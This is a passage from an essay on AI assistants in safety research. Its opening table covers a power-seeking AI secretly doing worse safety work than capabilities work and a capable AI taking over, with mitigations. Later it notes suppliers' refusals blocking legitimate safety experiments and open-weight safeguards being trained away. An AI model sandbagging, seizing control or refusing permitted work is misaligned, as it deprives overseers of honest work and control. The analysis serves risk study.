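| A power-seeking AI would secretly do worse work on safety than on capabilities | Use models too weak to plan this, and check their code and results | Whether a weak enough model would still be useful |
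| An AI able to help much would also be able to take over | Use it during the sweet spot, behind strong safeguards | Whether there is a sweet spot, and how long it lasts |

Carlsmith also names some practical problems. AI might learn to automate capabilities research much earlier than safety research, or there might be too little time left once it can automate safety research. Companies might also spend too little on safety, though that is within people's control.

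### How assistants differ from the older tools

The argument from precedent also needs assistants to resemble the older tools, and in several ways they don't.

Suppliers can meter an assistant, so the distribution of GPUs in spring 2026 may be a better precedent than the spread of frameworks. Large customers could again get priority when supply is short. But suppliers could also give approved safety researchers free tokens, as Google gave American students a free year of Colab Pro.

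They can also refuse particular requests. The supplier of an assistant can see what the user is trying to do, while a company that rents out GPUs sees little more than a program running. Suppliers can therefore set much more specific rules than Google's ban on deepfakes. They also have more chances to block legitimate safety experiments, as OpenAI's checks did with GPT-4.1, and such blocking would reduce f for safety research in particular.

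Many suppliers of AI assistants also develop frontier models. Google made its money from other products when it gave away TensorFlow, but an assistant is a frontier developer's main product, and a good assistant can help rivals catch up. Anthropic's limits on helping with frontier model development are an early sign of this conflict.

Users' payments also help to fund the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in which more capable AI increases output, and some of that extra output is spent on more computing and data. A hospital that used PyTorch paid Meta nothing, but a hospital that subscribes to an assistant gives a frontier developer a little more money for its next training run, even though it does no capabilities research itself. A safety group's subscription has the same effect, although the amount is tiny compared with what large companies spend. Because they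 now pay developers, the many applied users may matter more for AI risk than they did with the older tools.

Finally, an assistant may replace skill. A framework made skilled people more productive, but somebody still had to know how to design an experiment and find out why it had failed. If an assistant can do these things, groups without experienced engineers have the most to gain. They include small safety groups, hospitals and universities far from the main centres of AI research, but also people who have the money to do something reckless and have so far lacked the expertise. In programming, the evidence so far is that experienced programmers have gained more than beginners, but that could change as agents need less supervision.

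Cheaper skill doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between small and large groups. At the hourly rates that Chen and colleagues paid, $4 for an agent and $150 for a researcher, a group with $15,000 can buy 3,750 hours of an agent's work instead of 100 hours of a researcher's, and a group with $15 million can buy 3.75 million hours instead of 100,000. Both get 37.5 times as many hours, so the richer group can still buy a thousand times as many as the poorer one. The richer group may also own the GPUs to test what its agents propose, while the poorer group's agents have to wait for a GPU to become available.

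All of this applies less to assistants that run on open-weight models. Anyone with enough GPUs can download such a model, use it without usage fees, refusals or queues, and train away its safeguards. If open-weight assistants stay close to the best commercial ones, suppliers' rules will mostly affect people who can't run a large model themselves. That group includes many university safety researchers but no frontier developers.
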